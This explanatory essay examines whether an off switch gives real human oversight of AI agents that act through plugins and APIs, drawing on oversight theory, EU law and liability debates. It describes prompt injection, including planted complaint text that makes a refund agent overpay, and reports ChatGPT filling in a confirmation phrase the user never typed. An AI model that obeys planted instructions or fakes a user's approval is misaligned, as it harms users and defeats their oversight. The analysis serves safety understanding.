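# Human-in-the-loop safety for AI systems that act through plugins and APIs

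## The argument that a person can always stop the system

Human-in-the-loop safety is the practice of keeping a person involved in an automated system's work so that the person can approve or halt what it does. For most users of AI, it began to matter on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI introduced plugins for its chatbot, ChatGPT. A plugin is an add-on that lets an AI model use an outside service, such as a travel site or a mail account. Until then, ChatGPT had produced text and left any action to the reader. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explained that a language model can write useful instructions but another process has to follow them, and plugins supplied that process.

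Twelve outside companies built the first plugins. They included Expedia and Kayak for travel, Instacart for groceries, Slack for office messages, and Zapier, a service that links thousands of other applications. OpenAI itself ran a web browser and a code interpreter, which executes programs that the model writes, and it published the code for a plugin that searches a user's own files. At first, only some paying subscribers and some developers from a waiting list had access. OpenAI said the models could now take "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request.

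In the same post, OpenAI was fairly frank about the risks. It wrote that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and might help people defraud or mislead others. Its red teams, people who attack a product to find its weaknesses, had discovered ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. They had also carried out prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page, message or file and the model mistakes it for instructions. OpenAI described its precautions most concretely for the two plugins it ran itself. The browser could only make GET requests, which fetch a page, so it could not submit a form. The code interpreter had no internet connection.

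A day after ChatGPT plugins launched, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety but had also partnered with Zapier, which gave ChatGPT more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. One reply asked what plugins made possible that the API had not. An API lets one program trigger actions in another, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Developers were already using OpenAI's API to build its models into their own programs, so the reply is fair as a point about capability. But a subscriber can switch on a plugin without the thought that a developer has to give to connecting a model to a mail server.

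The press took up the worry within a week. *Elon Musk Wants to Pause AI* (2023), a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, asked what would stop ChatGPT from making a request to an unknown server. It also cited Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had been trying out plugins and recalled OpenAI's own research on the "unpredictable risks" of connecting the model to other systems. Others were pleased, including the programmer Simon Willison (2023), who wrote in a launch-day note that plugins made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool.

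### How an agent sends an email

Before plugins, a person had to carry out the steps a model suggested. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model without tools lists the steps and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. This was slow, but a person handled every step before it took effect. Nobody had to design that check, because the model could not act on its own.

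Tool calls removed the guarantee that a person can always stop the system. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model and carried out by other software, to use a plugin, API or program. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of tool calls, choosing each one based on earlier results. Agents were a small step from plugins. *On AutoGPT*, an essay on one of the first popular agents, describes a program that used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to generate tasks, put them in order and execute them, with plugins for browsing and an external memory to track progress.

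Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Maria that he will miss Thursday's meeting and to suggest Friday instead. The application gives the model this request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the fields that a call must fill in. For plugins in 2023, the plugin's maker supplied the list. A few days after plugins launched, Cardoso (2023), a Microsoft engineer, outlined the probable mechanism in *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work*. In his outline, the maker writes a specification of its API in a standard format, and software compiles it into a prompt that explains the API to the model. The sample code in *Function calling*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, includes a tool named send_email with two fields, the address and the body of the message.

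The model then outputs a tool call instead of an ordinary reply. The call contains the tool's name, Maria's address, the text of the message and an identifier. (If the address is missing, the model may first output a call to a contacts tool.) At this point the email exists only as structured text. According to the guide, the developer's application must then execute the call and return the result.

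So the application runs the matching code, which contacts the mail provider's server. The server accepts the request only if it comes with a stored credential, usually an access token, which is a string of characters that proves the user gave permission. The user probably gave it only once, perhaps months earlier. In *OAuth via different website*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer explains that plugins obtained their tokens by sending the user to a page of the outside service to grant permission, after which OpenAI called the service to get the token. From then on, the token gives access to the account whether or not the user is looking. It works equally well for a message the user wanted and for one that a prompt injection produced.

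The mail server accepts the message, forwards it towards Maria's inbox and returns a short status such as "sent". The application passes the status and the call's identifier back to the model, which outputs either a sentence for the user or another tool call. This can repeat as many times as the task requires. The user may see only one request and one answer, even when the model has made dozens of calls in between.

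A check fits naturally between the model's output and the application's execution of it. Software there can hold the call until a person allows or rejects it, an arrangement known as an approval gate. It matters that ordinary software holds the call, because a confirmation written by the model is part of the tool call and so cannot be a check on it. OpenAI's plugin documentation required developers to build a user confirmation flow for POST requests, which send data and can change something. In a forum thread, *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, one developer describes trying to do this with an extra field in the tool call, which the model was to fill in only when the user had typed a phrase such as "go for it". ChatGPT sometimes filled in the phrase when the user had typed nothing of the kind. The developer eventually got the flow to work by making the field compulsory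 and restricting it to a fixed list of phrases. Another developer in the thread tried much the same approach and found that the model still filled in the confirmation itself.

### Five points at which a person can act

A person has five chances to affect the outcome along the email's path, and can do much more at some than at others.

The earliest way to control the system is to set limits before any task begins. The user decides which accounts to connect and what the agent may do in them, such as drafting messages but not sending them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a current setting under which ChatGPT reads from an app freely but asks before changing anything. Developers set limits too. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin makers to request only the access they need and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers.

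The next option is to approve a plan. The agent lists what it is going to do (find Maria's address, check Friday's calendar, write to her) and the user agrees. But the user agrees before the message is written, so a sensible plan can still lead to a bad email, or to a good one sent to the wrong Maria.

A person approves an action after the system has written the full tool call but before the call runs. If the action is sending an email, the person can read the address and text, and has the most information anyone will have before the email goes out.

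Interrupting means halting the agent while it runs. The person needs an off switch, which is any means of doing this, such as a stop button or withdrawing the access token. There is almost no time to interrupt a single email, because the server accepts it very soon after the code runs. A person has more time to interrupt an agent working through a list of 400 customers, and stopping it after the fortieth spares the other 360.

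The last kind of oversight is reviewing the agent's actions afterwards. The user reads the sent folder or a log of the agent's calls, and can then apologise to Maria, tighten the limits or disconnect the account. The user usually can't unsend the email, so sending it was an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo.

The claim that a person can always stop the system literally refers to interruption. But much of the reassurance people take from it comes from the approval gate, where stopping an action prevents it entirely.

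### The four premises

In the weeks before the plugin launch, one reassurance about language models was that they could only talk. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* that language models talk only when someone tells them to, and that they cannot interface with a banking system unless people build and train them to do so. Smith was responding to fears of human extinction rather than smaller harms such as misdirected emails. Still, his exception turned out to be the important part of the claim, because the industry went on to build and train models to interface with other systems.

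The other reassurance was that people could turn the models off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an early version in an interview with ABC News about a week before the launch. BYU's *AI Transcript (Condensed)* records that when the interviewer asked whether there was a kill switch, Altman said yes, and that any engineer could decide to disable the model for the time being. Asked later about elections, he said, "We can turn things off." As further reassurance, he said that the model waits for someone to give it an input, and Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) quotes him calling it a tool "very much in human control".

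Altman's claim that a person can switch the system off was reasonable for the chatbot he was describing. Much more has to be true for the claim to hold for systems that act through plugins and APIs. The argument needs something like the following premises.

Premise 1: A person can halt the system.

Premise 2: That person will notice when something is going wrong.

Premise 3: Having noticed, the person will act in time.

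Premise 4: Halting the system will prevent most of the harm.

Conclusion: The system is safe enough to act in the world, provided that a person supervises it.

Altman's remarks support Premise 1 but don't address the others. They also concern an engineer who can disable the model for everyone but can't see an individual user's mailbox. The user who can see it controls only his own session and accounts. Even the engineer may have to turn off several systems. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes an OpenAI engineer who discovers that GPT-4 has gone rogue. Turning off ChatGPT would not be enough, since the model also ran behind several separate APIs. For an ordinary personal agent, though, Premise 1 is probably the safest of the four, because somebody can nearly always close the program or revoke the token.

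Premise 2 is doubtful because people tend to pay less attention to reliable machines. In a passage reposted by Willison (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that if a machine is right nearly all of the time, its supervisor becomes incapable of spotting the errors, and reviewing each decision shrinks to pressing the green button. "Incapable" is too strong as a general law, and Doctorow gives no measurements in the passage. But the mechanism he describes is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to overlook signs that it is wrong.

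Premise 3 fails when events happen faster than the supervisor can react. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why shutting things down can be hard, gives the examples of explosives in mid-detonation and flash floods, where an off switch is no use to someone who cannot react in time. The essay is mainly about an AI that improves itself very rapidly. Software agents can act too quickly to stop even without improving themselves, since a server can accept an email or a deletion before a person has finished reading the line that describes it.

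Whether premise 4 holds depends almost entirely on the action. Stopping an agent after it has deleted a customer database does not restore the database, but stopping one halfway through reorganising a folder of photographs leaves half the folder as it was, and the user can probably put the rest back.

The premises also multiply, because each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose the switch works in 99% of cases, the person notices trouble in 80% of those and acts in time in 70% of what remains, and halting then averts 60% of the harm. The share of harm averted is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.33. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion does not depend on any one of them. But a perfect switch would raise the result by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the existence of an off switch, the fact people cite most often, is the least informative one about how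 safe the arrangement is.

Comparisons with driving also entered the debate early. Someone replying to davidad argued that a model has no goals, and that giving it real-world controls is dangerous only in the way that using a self-driving car can be. After trying some early agents, O'Dell (2023) felt a shift of control and asked in *Why I Fired My AI Agent* whether it was time to "take the wheel". The comparison is less reassuring in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which argues from crashes of automated vehicles that automation moved human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the software.

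Cruise control is a closer comparison than any of these for the claim that a person can always stop the system. The driver sets a speed, keeps watching the road and takes back control by tapping the brake. All four premises appear to hold: the brake works, the driver can see the hazard, there are usually a few seconds in which to act, and slowing down prevents the crash or at least makes it less severe.

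### In the loop and on the loop

The argument is appealing partly because people use "human in the loop" in two senses. In the strict sense, an action does not happen until a person decides that it should. In the looser sense, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which is better called "human on the loop". One way to tell which a product has is to check whether it still sends an email when the person steps away, since a system with a human in the loop would wait for approval.

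In September 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier suggested in *LLMs and Tool Use* that more sensitive transactions should perhaps require a "verified human in the loop", even if that adds some friction. He was using the term in the strict sense, because a human adds friction only if the transaction has to wait for them. His reason was accountability. He argued that the law largely knows how to hold people responsible for misdeeds, and that the challenge is to stop them from passing that responsibility to a machine.

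The wording is less settled in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2024) states that there "SHOULD" be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny" tool calls, and the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), repeats the rule word for word. "A human in the loop" suggests the strict sense, but "the ability to deny" allows the loose one, since a person who watches calls scroll past with a stop button at hand arguably has that ability. The rule is also only a recommendation, because technical standards use SHOULD for recommendations and MUST for requirements. The 2026 version reserves MUST for such things as the metadata fields in each request. Both versions let application developers choose the form of user interaction.

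A single click in a product can take a user from deciding on each action to only being able, in principle, to step in. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a guide to a later way of connecting ChatGPT to outside APIs, explains that developers can mark an operation as consequential, such as booking and paying for a hotel room. ChatGPT then asks the user for confirmation every time. If the developer marks the operation as not consequential, the user sees an "always allow" button and can turn off the confirmations by pressing it once. The developer chooses which operations get the button but does not bear the loss if the label is wrong.

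The pressure is mostly towards fewer approval steps. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a plugin developer named Saif was worried about attacks on plugins with access to email, and knew that Zapier sent users to its website to approve each request. Saif still felt that Zapier's approach made the product worse to use, and asked for a middle ground. This is understandable, since users who have to approve everything an agent does lose much of the time it was meant to save them.

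Being able to stop a system is a much weaker safeguard than having to approve each action, but arguments for safety often shift from approval to stopping. Someone worries about an agent with access to a mail account and is told that a human stays in the loop, which sounds like a promise that nothing is sent without approval. When someone objects that no user will read hundreds of requests a day, the answer becomes that the user can always stop the agent. If an action has to wait for a decision, nobody needs to act quickly, and refusal prevents the harm because the harm has not begun. Safety then depends mainly on whether the person notices the problem. If the person can merely intervene, all four premises have to hold together. Relying on intervention may be good enough for an agent that tidies photographs, but it needs a separate defence for one that sends money, and evidence that approval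 gates work does not provide that defence.

### The reach of current personal agents

By autumn 2026, agents could act on far more than ChatGPT could through its first twelve partners. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a product that works around the clock, with its own cloud computer and browser and access to more than 4,000 apps. Users can also let a Dot control their own PC. Altman's model of 2023 waited for an input, but OpenAI promotes Dots as doing work before the user thinks to ask. In one of its examples, a Dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved, which put a human in the loop in the strict sense. Other parts of the design put the human on the loop. Dots start with built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask, users can add their own rules, and a user can open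 the Dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. When Dots research in the background without a request, OpenAI limits them to read-only tools, so they cannot send messages or change anything in an app. Each eligible subscriber starts with one Dot, and OpenAI envisions users directing teams of them.

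## Whether the power to switch a system off counts as oversight

The owner of a Dot can open its computer at any hour and shut it down. Whether that makes the owner its overseer has practical consequences, because companies and governments often agree to let an automated system act only when they are promised human oversight.

The argument that an off switch counts as oversight starts from ordinary delegation. The head of a letting agency hires staff, explains what she wants and lets them write to tenants without approving each letter. Nobody thinks she has lost control of the agency, because she can overrule any of them. On this view, authority consists in having the final say, however rarely she uses it. If she insisted on approving every letter, she would probably do her job worse, since she would have less time for the few that needed thought. The user of an agent seems to be in the same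 position, because he set the task and can end it.

In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, describes agents whose transactions a person must approve. As trust in the agents grows, Cognizant lets more of them act alone and bring in a person only when a transaction looks out of scope. Managers treat new employees in much the same way.

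Critics of the off switch can accept all of this about the manager and still deny that her veto explains it. Her staff tell her when a tenant threatens to sue. Each writes perhaps 30 letters a day, so she can read a sample. They hesitate before sending something outrageous, partly because they will have to answer for it. Now suppose she replaces them with staff who write 4,000 letters a day, report only that each letter went out, and have no job to lose. She has the same authority to dismiss any of them, but almost no chance of stopping a ruinous letter.

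A veto often works without anyone using it, because people expect it. Legislators, for example, drop a bill that they expect a president to veto. An off switch can affect software this way only if a developer builds in an equivalent of that expectation, such as Cognizant's flagging of odd transactions. In that case, the flag provides most of the protection, and the off switch would provide little without it.

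The two sides are defending different claims. One is about who is entitled to overrule whom, and the manager example supports it well. The other is about whether having a person there makes harm less likely. People who worry about an agent with access to a bank account are concerned with the second claim, because the right to stop a payment is little help to a user whose agent has already paid a fraudster.

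### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This might require a stop button for a factory robot, but for software that rates university applicants, it may be enough that an admissions officer can disregard the rating. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the workplace would ignore. An option still counts if it is unattractive, for example because it would halt a whole production line.

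Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what effect intervening would have. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.

A person has self-control if she can decide on any course open to her and then carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Acting quickly does not by itself remove self-control, and on their account a worker who presses the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, still has it.

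An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving other interests suitable weight. The paper's extreme case is a racist who oversees admissions software and deliberately marks down applicants of colour. Conflicts of interest are probably more common. For example, a personnel manager may have to keep a hiring system fair and also invite only the candidates who look strongest, and those duties can conflict.

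According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is awkward for any organisation that relies on a badly equipped overseer, because if she lacked the knowledge or the power to prevent a harm, she was not an effective safeguard and does not deserve the blame.

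The definition does not specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient. The team argues that different settings need different amounts, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but it makes the definition more useful for finding what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that it is good enough. The definition, including its "if and only if", rests on conceptual analysis and has no experimental support.

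Suppose a mail-order firm lets an AI agent answer complaints and pay refunds. The firm gives one employee, Dana, a screen that scrolls through the agent's tool calls and a button to stop it.

Dana has some causal power because she can halt all refunds at once, but she cannot cancel an individual refund, correct an amount or recall a payment. She has to hold up several hundred good refunds to prevent one bad one.

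The button gives Dana no epistemic access. If a customer plants text in a complaint that makes the agent refund ten times the price, she sees only an order number and an amount, in a line that looks much like the others. Her self-control will also suffer after a few hundred correct refunds, for the same reason as with the vehicle fleet.

An overseer may start with excellent intentions, but whether she keeps them depends on what happens when she stops the queue and turns out to be wrong. Dan Leiva, who founded the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that the person in the loop must be able to push the red button without penalty, because otherwise nobody will push it. Sterz and colleagues point out that even having to file a report after overriding a system may lead overseers to stop overriding it.

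A stop button alone therefore meets only part of one condition. But it does far more for a worker standing next to a robot arm, because the surroundings provide most of what the button lacks. The worker can see the arm and the colleague in its path, knows what a collision would look like, and can end the danger by pressing the button. People who defend off switches often seem to have a case like this in mind, and they are right about it.

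Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence the system. By that standard, Dana is overseeing the refunds, though not very effectively. If she goes to lunch with the button in her pocket, she can still switch the system off, but there is no oversight because nobody is supervising.

### Meaningful human control

Defenders of the off switch get more support from an account that assesses the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than the overseer alone. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners had proposed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". The principle won wide support, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

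The weapons debate included a disagreement similar to the one about vetoes. One scholar held that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures could preserve human control. Others insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, which is the strict sense of "human in the loop".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger but still be unable to go, because the process that produces their behaviour does not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines and derive two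 necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call one of them tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. They spell out "respond" using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method tracks a fact P if it meets two requirements:

- If P were true, the method would indicate P.
- If P were false, the method would not indicate P.

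Under the tracking condition, a system must get the right answer in the case at hand, and its behaviour must also change when the reasons of the people behind it change. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink before driving. With complex machines, someone other than the operator may be responsible. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, but he relies on engineers and inspectors for much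 of that check. If they failed him, the responsibility may be theirs.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A system can be under meaningful human control when it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it does not always track those of its operator. This is the best philosophical support for the manager comparison. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person's mere presence in the loop is enough, and they quote an earlier description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

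If Dana pressed her button, the refunds would stop. Tracking requires something different, which is that a refund would not go out if the complaint were fraudulent. The button can meet that requirement only when Dana knows about the fraud, so her lack of knowledge defeats tracking as well. Prompt injection is an especially clear failure of tracking. An agent that follows planted text is responding to human reasons, but they are the attacker's, and no sensible account would count those as the relevant ones. Tracing turns out better for Dana, because it leads past her to whoever decided to give her a stop button but no way to examine a refund.

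An agent with narrow permissions might pass both tests even when nobody is watching it, which is a reason to treat rules set in advance as a form of oversight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, however, that a system under meaningful control can still pursue bad goals, and that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European legislators have turned similar ideas into duties for companies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act does not define agents, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet its definition of an AI system. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while a customer-service agent that processes refunds mostly faces transparency duties, unless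 it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. Article 14 would therefore probably not protect Dana's customers, and it would not cover most personal agents that send email, but it is still a useful standard for judging such agents.

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or identify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place.

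Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The third column below follows Sterz and colleagues, who matched an almost final version of the text to their conditions.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves | What a stop button alone adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Nothing |
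| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | Nothing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Nothing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | A way to quit using it, but no way to reverse one output |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power and self-control | The interruption, if the halt really is safe |

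A provider who supplied only a stop button would omit most of the measures on this list. The provider would have some room to argue, because the words "as appropriate and proportionate" mean that not every system needs every measure. But it would be hard to argue that people can effectively oversee a hiring agent if they cannot interpret its output.

Clause (b) is odd. Sterz and colleagues observe that it singles out one psychological bias among many. Being aware of a bias also doesn't free a person from it. They describe paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items, some very concrete, like the stop button, and some very open, like understanding the system's limits. Little in the paragraph corresponds directly to fitting intentions. None of its five clauses mentions how many decisions one person may supervise or how much time each should get. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site,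 published the harsher criticism that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman overseers and that oversight may become an empty shell.

Another part of the Act fills some of the gap. Paragraph 2 of *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) explains that Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law, interprets the Act's requirements in terms of the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Environment matters because an expert with full authority may still accomplish little if her job allows her four seconds per case.

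Paragraph 5 of Article 14 goes much further than requiring a stop button, though only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. So the drafters knew how to require human approval before action, which is the strict sense of a human in the loop, but chose not to for most high-risk systems.

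None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes how an amending law postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026. Nannini and colleagues found that in early 2026 the technical standard on oversight was still a working draft and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. They also concluded that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Clause (a) may be one reason, since nobody can properly understand the limits of a system that keeps changing unobserved.

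### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could try to avoid this restriction by paying somebody to click "confirm" and then claiming that the decision is no longer solely automated.

Regulators anticipated that nominal human oversight could be used to avoid rules on automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites guidance from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 and the UK's Information Commissioner in 2020. Both warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated.

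Courts have also looked beyond the human's formal role. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a German credit-scoring agency argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic.

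On this approach, a person with only a stop button would almost certainly not count as human involvement, because she takes no part in the individual decision. If Dana's agent refused people credit instead of refunding them, each refusal would be solely automated, even though she could switch the agent off. Article 22 allows such decisions in some circumstances, such as with the explicit consent of the person affected, but it then requires safeguards that include a right to human intervention.

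The agreement test is weak when a system is rarely wrong. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 999 times, and a reviewer who approves everything without checking will agree all 1,000 times. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know what each does with the case the system gets wrong. Green adds that demanding more disagreement may do harm, because the evidence suggests that people tend to override algorithms in detrimental ways.

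### False assurance and the allocation of blame

Green argues more broadly that a requirement for human oversight can be worse than having none. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world and identified two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies prescribe. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance. Once a policy names a human safeguard, officials and the public worry less about the algorithm, and agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

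Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may inform only those that judges would pass anyway.

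Institutions can also describe the human role in conflicting ways when it suits them. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" for human staff when critics objected. Any company could do the same by advertising that its agent works while the owner sleeps, then calling it safe because the owner supervises it.

Green would make agencies justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human. His proposal is sensible but slow, and it suits a welfare ministry better than a person connecting an agent to a mailbox. His evidence comes largely from officials who receive a score or a recommendation, and watching an agent act is a somewhat different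 task. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on human oversight mixed and cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. But better overseers would answer only part of Green's complaint, because he argues that even effective oversight would lend legitimacy to a system that nobody should use.

When something goes wrong, the person in the loop is easy to blame because they are close to the failure. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that those who bought and supplied the system were more responsible than the staff who used it.

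The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, despite having had little control over what happened. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest also uses the term "liability sponge" for a person whose practical function is to absorb legal responsibility. It discusses the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Describing the crash as a failure to monitor is accurate, but it omits that the automation's reliability had made the pilots less vigilant.

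Fink makes a related point about civil servants, who may be formally accountable for decisions that they lack the time or understanding to influence. In her view, this sets them up for failure. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, similarly finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways that are often out of the human's control. It proposes that the law should recognise the differences between these arrangements and stop making scapegoats of the people in them. Sterz's conditions show why it is unfair to use someone as a crumple zone, since that person carries responsibility without the power, knowledge or self-control that would justify it.

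With agents, contracts can do the same thing to a whole business. The law firm Dickinson Wright's commentary *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, would shift some of the responsibility back. Both the companies that build agents and those that run them could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something.

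The reply to all this, which deserves some weight, is that somebody has to be responsible and that a named person takes more care than an anonymous department. Schneier argued for a verified human because it would stop people from passing responsibility to a machine, and Leiva also wants companies to name an actual human. Sterz and colleagues think it plausible that accountability makes overseers more attentive and keeps their intentions in line with their duties. Fink doubts that people are good at double-checking algorithms but thinks they can give those affected by a decision a hearing, which also requires an identifiable person.

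But deterrence works only on a person who could have acted differently. In an experiment where participants oversaw a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with one. If naming someone is supposed to work by making them feel responsible, giving them a powerless role seems to undermine that. Threatening Dana with dismissal might keep her awake, but it won't help her recognize a fraudulent refund. The same threat would be more useful against the manager who decided how many refunds she should watch and what her screen would show. So the reply is a good argument for naming someone, but a poor reason to choose the person who holds the button.

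### The UK's call for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. The UK's AI Security Institute had warned in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. It also reported "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

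Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The remaining guardrail, on control, is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

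This is better than an off switch alone. "Does what people want" is close to tracking, being able to tell when the system goes wrong is epistemic access, and being able to step in is causal power. But the release does not define control or specify who "we" are. An engineer at the developer, a regulator and the owner of a mailbox can each see and stop different things. The release also does not specify whether stepping in means approving an action or interrupting one, or how quickly a person must be able to do it.

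The scope is unclear too. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports a promise to seek human control "at every level" of AI development. That concerns how companies build models and may not cover an agent that pays invoices. Some detail may come soon, since the AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Agreement will be harder because President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

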